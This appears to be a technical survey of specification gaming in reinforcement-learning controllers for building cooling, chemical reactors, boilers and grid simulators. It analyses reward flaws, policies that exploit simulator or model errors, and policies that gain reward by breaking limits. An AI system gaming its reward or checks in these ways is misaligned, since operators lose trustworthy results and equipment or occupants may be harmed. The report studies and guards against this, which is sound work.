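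A split result like this is an ordinary trade-off, not in itself evidence of gaming. But it shows how much the ranking depends on the metric, since an evaluator that scored only survival would have placed the new design above the baseline. The evaluator's score guides the agents' search much as a reward guides training, so the resulting designs could likewise violate a requirement the score omits, such as a limit on coil forces. Praxist records its designs, findings and decisions, including negative results, so a reviewer can trace how a controller was developed.

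## Cases from heating and cooling plants

Unlike the fusion case, which involved a real machine and a first-hand witness, the heating and cooling cases come from simulators. In several of them, it is doubtful that the policy gamed anything. Most use a reward that combines energy use with discomfort, so the results depend heavily on how many kilowatts the designer treated as equivalent to one degree.

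### A data centre that was cheapest when coldest

*2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* (2023) is a question on Unmet Hours, a forum for people who simulate buildings. The user was trying reinforcement learning on a two-room data-centre model supplied with EnergyPlus. Choosing the lowest possible cooling setpoint always saved the most energy, because the cooling equipment then used somewhat more electricity but the simulated computers used much less. The user asked whether this was a flaw in the model.

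The effect itself is real. Warm computer chips leak more current, and server fans speed up in warm air. EnergyPlus' *Zone Internal Gains*, part of the program's documentation, gives the formula for processor power:

$$P_{\text{CPU}} = P_{\text{design}} \times s \times f(\text{load}, T_{\text{in}})$$

Here $P_{\text{design}}$ is the power at full load and at the design air temperature, $s$ is the fraction of the equipment switched on, and $f$ is a curve that depends on the computing load and the temperature of the incoming air. Two more curves determine the airflow and the fan power. The model's builder supplies all three curves. In another forum question, *IT Equipment*, a user asks why EnergyPlus uses this kind of formula and whether it comes from a publication.

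Small errors in these curves can change which policy is best. Suppose, for illustration, that the servers draw 100 kW and the cooling equipment draws 25 kW, and that each extra degree of cooling raises cooling power by 3%, or 0.75 kW. If each degree also cuts server power by 1%, or 1 kW, the coldest setpoint uses the least total power. If it cuts server power by only 0.5%, or 0.5 kW, the coldest setpoint uses more total power than a warmer one. Real server fans have a minimum speed, so their savings must level off as the air gets colder. A curve that kept falling beyond that point would be a simulator flaw.

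The forum question gives neither the curves nor any measurements from real servers, so the saving could be genuine or an artefact of the simulation. The evidence grade is "seen in simulation", but it rests on one user's account, which omits the reward and the number of training runs. On real equipment, the controller would command the lowest setpoint all year round. The cooling plant would have little spare capacity, and moisture could condense on cold surfaces. If the curves were wrong, the electricity bill would also rise.

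A temperature term in the reward removes the incentive. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) used the same data-centre model and also counted the computers' power. Its reward gave each room up to 1 point for being close to 23.5 °C, and subtracted 0.1 points for each degree outside the range of 23 to 24 °C and 1 point for each 100 kW of power. A policy that kept both rooms at 20.5 °C would lose about 2.5 points, equal to the penalty for 250 kW. The whole building drew only 126 kW on average under its built-in controller, so no power saving could make up for keeping both rooms that cold.

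Moriyama and colleagues' policy cut total power by 22%. When they trained it on weather from three climates, 99.6% of the temperatures were between 22 and 25 °C. But total power includes the power used by the computers, so some of the saving may still depend on the server curves.

Leaving the computers' electricity use out of the reward would create the opposite problem. A policy rewarded only for saving cooling power could let the rooms warm up, making the server fans use more electricity, which the reward would not count.

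### A task whose best answer is no cooling

In the simplest task set by Chervonyi and colleagues, the best policy is to run no chillers. They required the reward to reach its maximum of 1 when power use is zero, and they set no temperature limit. In another easy task, the policy chooses the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and the best choice is the highest available, which is 75 °F (24 °C). Water that warm would barely cool a room or dry its air.

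Both tasks illustrate a reward flaw, but the designers intended these answers, so neither is a discovered exploit. At a real plant, turning off the chillers would not damage them, but the server rooms they cool would overheat.

In a harder version, Chervonyi and colleagues added the missing requirements. Choosing zero or three chillers ended the episode, and the supply water temperature had to stay within a range. The best policy then used one or two chillers, depending on the weather. All three algorithms they tested had solved the version without limits, but only one found the best policy in the harder one. A designer who closes a loophole may therefore end up with an under-trained policy and has to check for that separately.

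### How many kilowatts a degree is worth

Much of the research on learned building control uses a reward of this form:

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,D$$

$P$ is the power in watts, and $D$ is how many degrees the room is outside its limits. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between energy and comfort, and the two $\lambda$ factors put watts and degrees on a common scale. *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (Wang, Willes and colleagues, 2023) used this form with its default equal weights. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also used equal weights and scaled power by 0.0001 per watt.

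Suppose the comfort scale is 1 per degree. With equal weights, one degree of discomfort then carries the same penalty as 10 kW of power use. Switching off a 5 kW load therefore increases the reward as long as the room is less than 0.5 °C outside its limits. For a 50 kW load, the threshold is 5 °C.

The first figure is tolerable, and it matches the buildings on which researchers often test these rewards. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) reports that two kinds of learned controller drew between 3.2 and 5.9 kW on average in a five-zone test building. An engineer who used the same reward settings for a plant ten times as large would train the policy to allow ten times the discomfort.

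The break-even point compares the reward at a single moment, but the linear penalty has a further weakness over longer periods. Suppose that keeping a hall one degree cooler takes a steady 12 kW. Each degree outside the limit then saves 12 kW for a penalty worth 10 kW, so the best policy is to switch the cooling off altogether. If it takes only 8 kW per degree, the best policy is to stay exactly at the limit. A small change in the building or the weather could therefore tip the policy from one to the other. If the penalty used the square of the deviation instead, the hall that needs 12 kW per degree would settle 0.6 °C outside its limit.

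Variations on the formula can have their own side effects. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, divide the energy penalty by $\sqrt{1+D}$ so that the policy can use more energy when rooms are uncomfortable. But discomfort then lowers the penalty for a given amount of energy. With the energy weight of 0.75 from their main study and the scales assumed above, a little discomfort would raise the reward whenever the heat pump drew more than about 6.7 kW. This is unlikely to matter in a small house (their simulated pilot home averaged about 0.3 kW), but it could in a larger building.

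Their $D$ is also an average over all rooms. In a ten-room house, one bedroom that is 2 °C too cold adds only 0.2 °C to the average, so the policy gains little by heating a room that is expensive to keep warm. In their simulation of a real house, one bedroom fell up to 2 °C below its limit in the coldest months, while the other rooms had only minor violations. Averaging may have contributed, but the heating circuit may also have been too weak for that room.

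All the break-even figures are invented for illustration. A reviewer can find this kind of flaw without a trained policy by dividing the two penalty rates and asking the plant's owner whether the result is acceptable.

### Policies that saved energy and missed the limits

Wang and colleagues compared two learning methods against fixed setpoints in a simulated data centre and a simulated warehouse. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) compared two other methods, PPO and SAC, against a rule-based controller in a simulation of eight homes in Morocco.

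| Simulated building | Controller | Energy (kWh) | Time outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, hot climate | Fixed setpoints | 154,233 | 0% |
| | Q-learning | 143,545 | 26.5% |
| | Deep Q-network | 149,544 | 7.0% |
| Warehouse, hot climate | Fixed setpoints | 28,429 | 4.6% |
| | Q-learning | 24,621 | 36.2% |
| | Deep Q-network | 25,639 | 10.9% |
| Eight homes | Rule-based | 8,330 | 46.6% |
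| | SAC | 6,034 | 37.8% |
| | PPO | 8,126 | 15.4% |

In the data centre, Q-learning cut energy use by 7% but left the temperature outside the limits of 18 to 27 °C about a quarter of the time. The policy seems to have sacrificed temperature control to save energy. The designers had made this possible by including three commands, out of ten, that set the cooling to 28, 29 or 30 °C, all above the upper limit. A simple action constraint could have removed those three commands.

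Wang and colleagues' results tables do not give the reward that each controller earned. If the fixed setpoints would have earned more, the learned policies were under-trained rather than gaming the reward. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* reports such a result: a rule-based controller earned a higher reward than PPO, SAC and a third learning method in all three climates. It is therefore unclear whether the violations in the simulated data centre and warehouse were gaming. On real equipment, the likely harm would be overheated servers or spoiled goods, depending on how far the temperature went beyond the limit, which the percentage of time in violation does not show.

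Ziadi and colleagues' SAC policy used 27.6% less energy than the rule-based controller and spent less time outside the temperature limits. Even so, the median room accumulated 4,513 degree-hours outside the limits in a year, and the worst, a small room with eight occupants, accumulated 10,713. (One degree-hour is one degree outside for one hour.) At least one room was outside its limits for about 3,300 hours of the year, so the worst room must have been more than 3 °C outside, on average, during its violations. Ziadi and colleagues say the policy failed to predict how fast the crowded room would heat up, but a reward that penalized energy use too heavily could have produced the same pattern.

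Their PPO policy also passed a mathematical safety check, with a reported margin of 2.0 °C. The check was meant to guarantee that rooms starting between 20 and 26 °C would stay in that range. But at least one room was outside the range 15.4% of the time, so the guarantee cannot have held for the whole simulated year. Readers should check which conditions such a guarantee covers and compare them with the simulation results.

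### Comfort that counts only when people are present

Jang and colleagues' reward ignores discomfort when the building is empty. When people are present, it penalises the policy if a standard comfort formula predicts that more than 20% of them would be dissatisfied. At 21%, the penalty equals that for drawing 21 kW, several times what their type of test building draws. A policy therefore gains nothing by making people uncomfortable to save energy during working hours.

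At night and on weekends the reward counts only energy use, so the best policy runs the equipment as little as possible while still restarting it in time for the building to reopen. Most owners want the equipment to run somewhat less when the building is empty. But an office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and reopens at 8 a.m. on Monday is empty for 62 hours, long enough for pipes to freeze in a cold winter or for mould to start in a humid summer. Jang and colleagues do not report such damage, and this example was constructed to illustrate a flaw in the reward.

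Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ziadi and colleagues allow a heating setpoint below 15 °C, which should keep indoor pipes from freezing as long as the heating works. This minimum does less to prevent damp, which also depends on humidity.

The occupancy signal could also become a loophole. In Ziadi and colleagues' simulation, people come and go on a fixed schedule, whatever the temperature. In a real building with occupancy sensors, people may leave a cold room, which would end the penalty. A controller that kept learning in the building could discover this, but one trained only on a fixed schedule could not.

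### Short cycling

Short cycling means switching a compressor on and off in quick succession. Each start strains the motor and bearings, so frequent starts wear the machine out early. A reward based only on energy use and comfort does not penalize starts. It can even encourage them, because the controller uses the least energy by keeping the room right at its comfort limit, where a small change in temperature is enough to turn the equipment on or off.

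Manjavacas and colleagues anticipated the problem when they designed a controller for a heat pump and underfloor heating. They tried intervals as short as five minutes between commands, found no substantial improvement in performance, and settled on 30 minutes, partly to protect the compressor. A policy that alternated between on and off at every step would start the compressor six times an hour with a five-minute interval, but only once an hour with a 30-minute interval.

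However, the limit applies only to commands, and the heat pump also has its own controls. If the policy closes most of the floor valves, little water circulates, and the heat pump may reach its target temperature within minutes and stop. It could then start and stop several times between two commands. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for compressor starts to the reward in future work. They report no short cycling by their policy, so the evidence grade is "anticipated only". A direct limit on starts, like the two-hour rule that Luo and colleagues enforced at their chiller plants, would limit short cycling from either cause.

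### The end of an episode

Nothing that happens after a simulated episode ends affects its score. Chervonyi and colleagues used episodes of ten steps, or 50 minutes of plant time. A large building can stay cool for longer than that after its chillers stop. Unless it triggers some limit first, a policy can use up the stored cold and leave the work of restoring it until after the episode ends.

Ending the episode when the policy breaks a limit also fails to deter violations at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. In a hypothetical ten-step episode, a plant drawing 500 kW earns 0.67 per normal step under Chervonyi and colleagues' reward formula. Suppose that switching everything off breaks a limit, earning 1 for that step but ending the episode. Doing so at the first step forfeits nine later rewards of 0.67 each, but doing so at the tenth increases the reward for that step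 from 0.67 to 1 with no later loss. A policy can exploit this only if its inputs indicate which step it is on, and the readings that Chervonyi and colleagues list do not include a clock.

Manjavacas and colleagues' policy takes the date as an input. They trained it on simulated heating seasons, in which heat left in the floor at the end of the season earns no reward. The policy with the highest reward would therefore stop heating some hours before the season ended. The real house was still in use after the simulated season ended, and the trial there ran until 5 April. Nothing suggests that the policy had learned to stop early, since most of the valves stayed open most of the time.

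An episode can also end because the simulator fails. *The Cooling System can't maintain proper air temperatures in the room* (tri.ton99, 2021) describes such a failure in a model based on the same EnergyPlus data centre. When the user raised the computers' power from 200 to 1,500 watts per square metre, the program calculated a roof temperature of −16,350 °C and stopped. No learning algorithm was involved, but where every step has a negative reward, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, a policy can gain from ending the episode early, even by crashing the simulator. Developers can prevent this by making the penalty for a crash larger than the total penalty possible over the rest of the episode.

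### Hot-water tanks

In hot-water systems, the reward and the simulator can both omit the same requirement. *Legionella* bacteria, which cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in water between about 20 and 45 °C. Building operators therefore commonly store hot water at 60 °C, which is hotter than showers require.

Suppose a designer rewards a policy for saving energy and for delivering water at 42 °C or more. A tank at 45 °C meets the temperature requirement and, in a 20 °C room, loses about 38% less heat than a tank at 60 °C. A heat pump also works more efficiently at the lower temperature. The policy would therefore score well by keeping the tank at a temperature where harmful bacteria can survive and grow. No alarm would go off, because the water would feel hot and the equipment would be running normally. This example is hypothetical, but the harm would be more serious than in any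 other case in this section.

A minimum tank setpoint removes the incentive to underheat the water more reliably than a penalty, which a large enough energy saving could outweigh. Hot water rises, so a sensor near the top of the tank may read 60 °C while the water at the bottom is still lukewarm. If the setpoint applies only to that sensor, a policy can satisfy it by heating just the top of the tank, so the operator also has to check the temperature lower down and in the pipes.

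### Few of these controllers have reached real buildings

Manjavacas and colleagues write that real-world applications remain extremely limited and that commercial controllers of this kind hardly exist. Chervonyi and colleagues left the transfer to a real facility for future work, and Moriyama and colleagues were still planning to try their controller in an IBM data centre. Luo and colleagues did run live trials, but they trained their policy on plant data rather than in a simulator.

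In *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) described a simulator they had built of a California office building, where they planned live trials. They warned that reinforcement-learning policies are prone to learning false patterns from a simulator. They reported no policy that had done so in their building, so this problem too is only anticipated.

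Manjavacas and colleagues tested their controller in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Before the trial, they had to retrain it because the house lacked some sensors used in the simulation. They also had to add shower steam to the simulation, because people left bathroom doors open and the humidity readings jumped. The rooms mostly stayed within their limits during the trial, but the weather was mild and they did not compare the controller with an ordinary one.

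Some rooms got too warm. A policy that overheats rooms might be exploiting a flaw, so the team checked its commands as well as the temperatures. The valves to those rooms had been fully closed while the temperature kept rising, and the team concluded that the heat came mainly from sunlight through the windows. However, the recorded commands did not always match the valve positions, because the Wi-Fi link to the valve relays sometimes dropped out. A valve could then stay in its old position until the next command half an hour later. An investigator would need the measured valve positions to tell a bad command from one that never arrived.

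## Cases from chemical processes and power-plant boilers

There is less evidence of specification gaming in chemical reactors and boilers than in cooling plants, although reactors and boilers can fail more violently. The literature consists mostly of warnings, reward functions with visible gaps, and methods for preventing exploitation. There is no clear known case of a trained policy gaming its reward, in simulation or on real equipment. The closest example is from a simulated wastewater digester, where a simple optimiser (not a reinforcement-learning policy) scored well while feeding the digester in a way that could have been unsafe.

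### Rewards without safety terms

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark. According to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the simulation shuts down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if one of three vessels becomes too full or too empty. A shutdown ends the 48-hour episode early, which deters a policy only if its rewards are positive. The rule also doesn't discourage a hypothetical policy from running at 2,990 kPa, where a small disturbance would shut the plant down. The study reports no policy that did this.

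Other simulated reactors have rewards with no safety term. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy opens and closes a valve on a stirred-tank reactor, a tank that reactants flow through continuously. Its reward is

$$r = -\left(u^2 + 10^6\,(C - C_{\text{ref}})^2\right)\cdot\frac{e^{5t/T}-1}{e^{5}-1}$$

Here $u$ is the valve opening, $C$ is a concentration with target $C_{\text{ref}}$, $t$ is the time since the episode began, and $T$ is the episode's length. The last factor rises from 0 to 1 but is only 0.08 halfway through, so the first half of an episode carries about 6% of the total weight. The formula does not include temperature, so a policy could let the reactor overheat early on with almost no penalty, provided the concentration was right at the end. Temperature affects the reaction, which gives some indirect protection,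 and the study describes the learned control as smoother than its baseline, so the flaw is anticipated rather than observed.

*Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (2019) likewise rewards only the product concentration at the end of a batch. The policy, trained on a simplified model, achieved the same reward as a conventional optimal-control calculation. This comparison is a useful check because a policy that beat the calculated optimum would probably be exploiting an error in the code. It does not test the model, because both methods used the same one.

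Designers can add the missing terms to the reward, but the new terms have weaknesses too. In its demonstration of limits, *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated processes for testing controllers, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the controller breaks a limit and lets the episode continue. Breaking a limit therefore raises the total reward whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty.

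*ChemGymRL* (2023) warns that the small extra rewards designers give for progress can make an unintended policy optimal. The virtual worker that loitered near a robot was collecting such rewards. One remedy is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to every state and bases the extra reward only on the change in that number. Moving away then subtracts as much reward as moving closer added, so going back and forth gains nothing.

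### An early reward based on one pressure reading

Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, used reinforcement learning to work out how operators should respond to a fault. They simulated a vinyl acetate plant in which the pressure of the ethylene feed suddenly rose by 20%. Once a minute for 30 minutes, the policy changed the setpoint of the PID controller that regulates pressure in a vaporiser. The reward was

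$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 50\,|s - 0.784|)$$

where $s$ is the pressure reading and 0.784 is its normal value. The policy restored the normal pressure within a few minutes, while the PID controller alone had not settled after 30.

The reward is zero whenever the reading is 0.02 or more from normal, so an excursion of 0.3 scores no worse than one of 0.03 that lasts as long. The reward also leaves out product quality, valve wear, conditions elsewhere in the plant and anything that happens after half an hour.

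The reward also equates a normal reading with a normal plant. If the pressure sensor drifted, the policy would earn full reward by moving the real pressure away from normal. During some faults, an experienced operator might also want a lower pressure than usual. Kubosawa and colleagues report neither problem, so both are hypothetical. In their design, a human operator decides whether to adopt each procedure.

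The team later worked with a real methanol distillation plant that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes a policy that adjusts a simulator until its readings match the plant's. The reward can automatically give less weight to sensors that the simulator matches poorly. This helps when a sensor is faulty, but it would do the same to a correct sensor that exposed an error in the simulator. In the reported test, the estimated methanol content of the feed was generally within 2% of laboratory samples after the first few measurements, so the weighting seems to have done no harm there.

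### Impossible distillation columns

Process simulators solve large sets of equations and sometimes return an impossible answer, or none. In *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning*, van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022) used a policy to design a series of distillation columns in Aspen Plus, a commercial simulator, with a reward based on profit. They subtracted €5 million from the reward for each nonsensical result, such as a column whose contents boiled at a higher temperature than the steam heating them, and €10 million for each failed simulation.

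These penalties are small compared with the profits, which reached €1,311 million a year for the best design. If the simulator credited the sales from an impossible column, and those sales added more than €5 million, they would have outweighed the penalty.

There is no sign that this happened. Simulations failed to converge in at most 0.03% of runs, and the best learned design earned less than a conventional one, which made €1,445 million. A valuable exploit would probably have beaten the conventional design. Some doubt remains because 24% of the runs in one experiment and 35% in another converged with warnings, which van Kalmthout and colleagues do not describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce a suspected simulator bug. For a distillation column, an engineer could enter the learned design by hand and check its heat balance. Specification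 gaming is only anticipated in this case, which concerns design rather than control.

### A digester that produced more gas on paper

An anaerobic digester uses microbes to turn sewage sludge and food waste into biogas. If operators overfeed it, acids build up and can stop the process. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* (Yunus, Jalla and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing the daily feed, using a calibrated model of a large plant in the southeastern United States, but none of the new controllers ran the plant itself.

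One of them, a "greedy" optimiser, chose each day's feed to maximise that day's gas production. Its modelled output was 17,236 m³ of gas a day, compared with 13,372 m³ for the operators' own feeding. It relied on large, rapid swings in the feed, which Yunus and colleagues call impractical and potentially unsafe. The swings would also wear out valves and pumps.

The optimiser scored well on its own objective but failed the owner's, mainly because of a flaw in the reward, which covered only the current day. The comparison also favoured the optimiser, because Yunus and colleagues scored every controller along the same recorded sequence of plant conditions. The acidity therefore stayed at its recorded level whatever the optimiser fed, and the optimiser was credited with the gas from a heavy feed without the acid that might have followed. This case falls just short of the grade "seen in simulation"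 because that grade requires a trained policy.

The reinforcement-learning policy in the same study was much more cautious. Its reward subtracted 2 points on any day when acidity left the safe range, which equaled the reward for two standard deviations of extra gas. Without outside limits, the policy cut the food waste and grease to very low levels. A separate layer of limits restored a minimum amount, changing 87.7% of the daily commands. A reviewer of such a system needs to test the limits at least as carefully as the policy, because they determine most of the commands that reach the plant.

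The model also overestimated gas production. It predicted 13,307 m³ a day under the learned policy, 39% more than the plant produced under its operators. After Yunus and colleagues corrected for this, the policy's advantage over the operators was 2.7%, with a 52% probability that there was any advantage.

### When a constraint violation is gaming

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) compares two ways of applying reinforcement learning to a simulated polymerisation reactor. The reactor makes a plastic in batches, and a cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger remove the heat it gives off. Its operating limits include one on the adiabatic temperature, which is roughly the temperature the contents would reach if cooling failed and the remaining raw material reacted.

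In the direct approach, the policy sets the feed rate and the temperatures of the two cooling-water supplies. In the recipe approach, it chooses the 14 numbers in an operating recipe, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what reactor temperature to hold. Ordinary PID loops then carry out the recipe.

Brandner and Lucia trained both kinds of policy on three rewards: one for product mass, one for short batches, and one for both. Every reward included a high penalty for violating a limit and a penalty for abrupt commands. They then tested the policies on batches with 50 different starting conditions.

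| Controller | States that violated a limit | Average batch time |
|---|---|---|
| Best direct policy | 1.54% | Longer than the fixed recipe's |
| Recipe policies (all three rewards) | 0% | Over an hour shorter than the fixed recipe's |

The direct policy in the table was the best of 288. Only 58 finished all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and only two of those 58 violated limits in fewer than 5% of states. Typical direct policies therefore did much worse than the 1.54% violation rate in the table. The recipe policies' perfect record is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will never violate a limit. Even if the 50 starting conditions were a fair sample, a policy that violated a limit in one batch in 20 would have about an 8% chance of passing all 50.

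A violation is gaming only if it increases the policy's total reward. Suppose each violation subtracts 10 points and each hour saved adds 100. A policy that commits six violations to finish an hour early gains 40 points, so training will reinforce the violations. If the six violations save no time, the policy loses 60 points, and more training or a better algorithm might eliminate the violations.

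Brandner and Lucia's direct policy looks like the second case. Its violations incurred penalties, and it was still slower than a fixed recipe. Brandner and Lucia do not report how the fixed recipe would have scored on the same reward, so some of the violations may have produced a small gain. An investigator could settle the question by replaying the batches with only the offending commands corrected. A lower total reward would show that the violations had increased it.

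The recipe policies probably did better because they had fewer ways to go wrong. Experts had designed the recipe's structure, and the PID loops kept correcting the temperature between the policy's decisions. Brandner and Lucia have not yet tried the method on a real reactor.

### How a policy exploits a model fitted to plant data

A policy can come to exploit the errors in a model fitted to a plant's records in four steps:

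1. The model learns from operators' records, which say little about commands outside the normal range.
2. For unfamiliar commands, the model extrapolates. Some of its predictions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic.
3. Training tries many commands and reinforces those with the highest predicted reward. This favours commands for which the model is too optimistic.
4. The model then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next one. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026), which forecasts the effects of aeration plans up to 36 hours ahead, notes that errors compound in this way.

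Suppose 100 unfamiliar boiler settings would all give an efficiency of 93%, and a model predicts each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest prediction will typically be about 95.5%. The apparent gain of 2.5 points is entirely model error, and comparing more settings in the model would make it larger.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy can exploit a model's errors and perform very well in the model but very poorly on the real system. They therefore penalise combinations of plant state and command that rarely occur in the records. On a simulated industrial benchmark, their method beat the alternatives on 14 of 16 datasets.

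The penalty cannot make up for missing information, however. When the data came from a bad controller that never varied its behaviour, the method scored −322. With 20% random commands in the data, the score rose to −126, but few plant owners would allow that many random commands.

The problem can also occur without a model of the plant. Some algorithms estimate the future reward from each command directly from recorded data. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain that the standard calculation assumes the next command will be the one with the highest estimated reward, even if nobody has ever tried it. Overestimates for untried commands then raise the estimates for the commands that lead up to them. Algorithms that consider only recorded commands avoid this, but when they controlled the paper's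 simulated reactor, it often settled slightly away from the target.

### DeepThermal at four coal plants

The best-documented industrial use of a fitted model is *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a policy to improve combustion in Chinese coal-fired power plants. The boilers have 70 to 100 important controls, including the valves that supply air at dozens of points around the burner. The simulator was a neural network fitted to one or two years of records from each plant, with separate parts for grinding the coal, burning it and making steam.

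The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and nitrogen oxide reduction at 0.2. Violations of safety limits on load, pressure and temperature counted as costs, and the controller was trained to keep their expected weighted total below a threshold. Because the threshold applies to the expected total, it still permits an occasional serious violation if costs are low the rest of the time.

Zhan and colleagues did not let the policy learn freely from the simulator. Starting from a recorded plant state, they simulated a short sequence of commands and put each step through two checks:

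- **Is the prediction stable?** They added small random changes to the simulator's inputs. If the prediction varied too much, they discarded the step.
- **Is the situation familiar?** A second network estimated how common the combination of state and command was in the records. They kept uncommon steps but reduced the reward.

The policy then learned from a mixture of real records and the remaining simulated steps. The reduced reward was

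$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,\max(0,\; l - p)}$$

where $p$ measures how familiar the situation is, $l$ is the threshold for full reward, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$, a situation that falls 0.2 below the threshold earns half the reward. The formula works because DeepThermal's rewards are always positive. With a negative reward, such as minus the fuel used, the same division would shrink the loss and attract the policy to unfamiliar situations.

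Tests on simulated robots suggest how much such penalties matter. On one set of records with an average score of 1,022, an algorithm that used its fitted model without a penalty for uncertain predictions scored 140. A version with the penalty scored 892, and Zhan and colleagues' method scored 1,264. With more varied records of another robot, the algorithm without the penalty did nearly as well as Zhan and colleagues' method.

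Neither check would catch a model whose predictions are stable but wrong in familiar situations. The hotel simulator described earlier would have been such a model, since moving a valve in it often had no effect even though the records contained many valve movements. In addition, DeepThermal's penalty applies only to the reward, so the training could still rely on a simulated safety cost that was too low.

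At the plants, the policy only recommended settings, and operators made the changes. Zhan and colleagues report six tests at two of the four plants, each lasting one to about two hours. Combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value, depending on the test. They estimate that a half-percent improvement at a 600 MW unit would save over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

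These figures compare the start of each test with the best value reached afterwards, without a parallel period of normal operation, so some of the gain may be ordinary fluctuation. The tests were also too short to reveal slow damage, such as corrosion of the boiler tubes. Burning coal with less air can raise efficiency but risks leaving fuel unburned, and the oxygen in the exhaust gas fell in some tests. However, the carbon left in the ash also fell where the team reports it, which suggests the coal was burning more completely, and nothing in the results points to gaming.

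Zhan and colleagues believed DeepThermal was the first system of its kind in critical industrial use, and they planned to retrain it every few months as the equipment aged. Few similar systems seem to have followed, and four years later Durkin and colleagues still described real-world use as rare in chemical processing and power generation.

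## Cases from power-grid simulators

Studies of learned grid control are easier to compare than those of boilers and reactors because many teams train their policies in the same simulator, Grid2Op. The French grid operator RTE publishes Grid2Op and now uses it in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions it launched in 2019. In the work described here, one policy, trained in a different simulator, clearly cut costs by breaking limits that its reward left out. A policy could also exploit the other flaws described here, but nobody reports one doing so.

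### What a grid agent commands

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the substations that supply towns and factories. Power spreads over all the available paths, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats and sags towards the ground.

Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describe the commands that an agent can give in Grid2Op every five minutes:

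- **Line switching** connects or disconnects a line.
- **Substation splitting** changes which lines, generators and loads are joined inside a substation. Each connects to one of two conducting bars. Moving some of them to the other bar turns one junction into two and reroutes the power.
- **Redispatch and curtailment** change what goes into the grid. Redispatch raises the output of some power stations and lowers that of others, and curtailment limits wind or solar output.
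- **Storage** commands charge or discharge batteries, on grids that have them.

Switching and splitting cost almost nothing, while changing generation is expensive. Splitting also offers far more options. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible splitting actions at a substation with seven connections and over 65,000 configurations at some larger ones.

*Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2018) describes the competition's first simulator and gives a small example with four substations. Demand at one of them rises by 50 MW and overloads a line. If the agent does nothing, the simulator disconnects that line, its power shifts to the others and overloads three more, and the whole grid goes dark. The agent can prevent this by splitting one substation.

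### What ends an episode and what the simulator omits

Grid2Op ends an episode early if any load or generator loses its connection to the grid. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the agent must wait before reconnecting it. By default, the agent can change only one substation and one line per step, and then must wait before changing them again. These are action constraints, much like the two-hour rule Luo and colleagues used for chillers.

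Real operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Sources disagree about whether Grid2Op enforces it. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) write that breaking the rule ends an episode. Van der Sar and colleagues say that the standard rules do not account for possible failures, and Marchesini and colleagues list proper N-1 security as a future improvement. A policy trained in Grid2Op may therefore not have learned to keep spare capacity.

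The simulator can include an "opponent" that cuts lines without warning. Van der Sar and colleagues tested agents on a 14-substation grid with and without one. A greedy agent, which simulates every available action and picks the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line, completed every episode without the opponent but survived 9% of the time steps with it. For a policy trained with PPO, the share of time steps survived fell from 87% to 5%.

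Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, report a similar drop between two 2020 competitions that differed only in the opponent. An agent from the first competition scored 58 under its rules but 19 under the rules of the second. The winner of the second competition, which had trained with the opponent, scored 71 under the first set of rules and 61 under the second.

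An agent that runs a grid with no spare capacity does well on the written objective but fails an unwritten one, so this might count as specification gaming seen in simulation. However, the result for a simple program that only reconnects lines also fell, from 26 to 11, so the harder task caused much of the drop.

Grid2Op leaves out other things that matter to an operator:

- The simulator handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand itself, so the agent never learns to do so.
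- Agents can connect any element to either bar, which real substations do not always allow.
- An overloaded line simply disconnects, whereas real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs.
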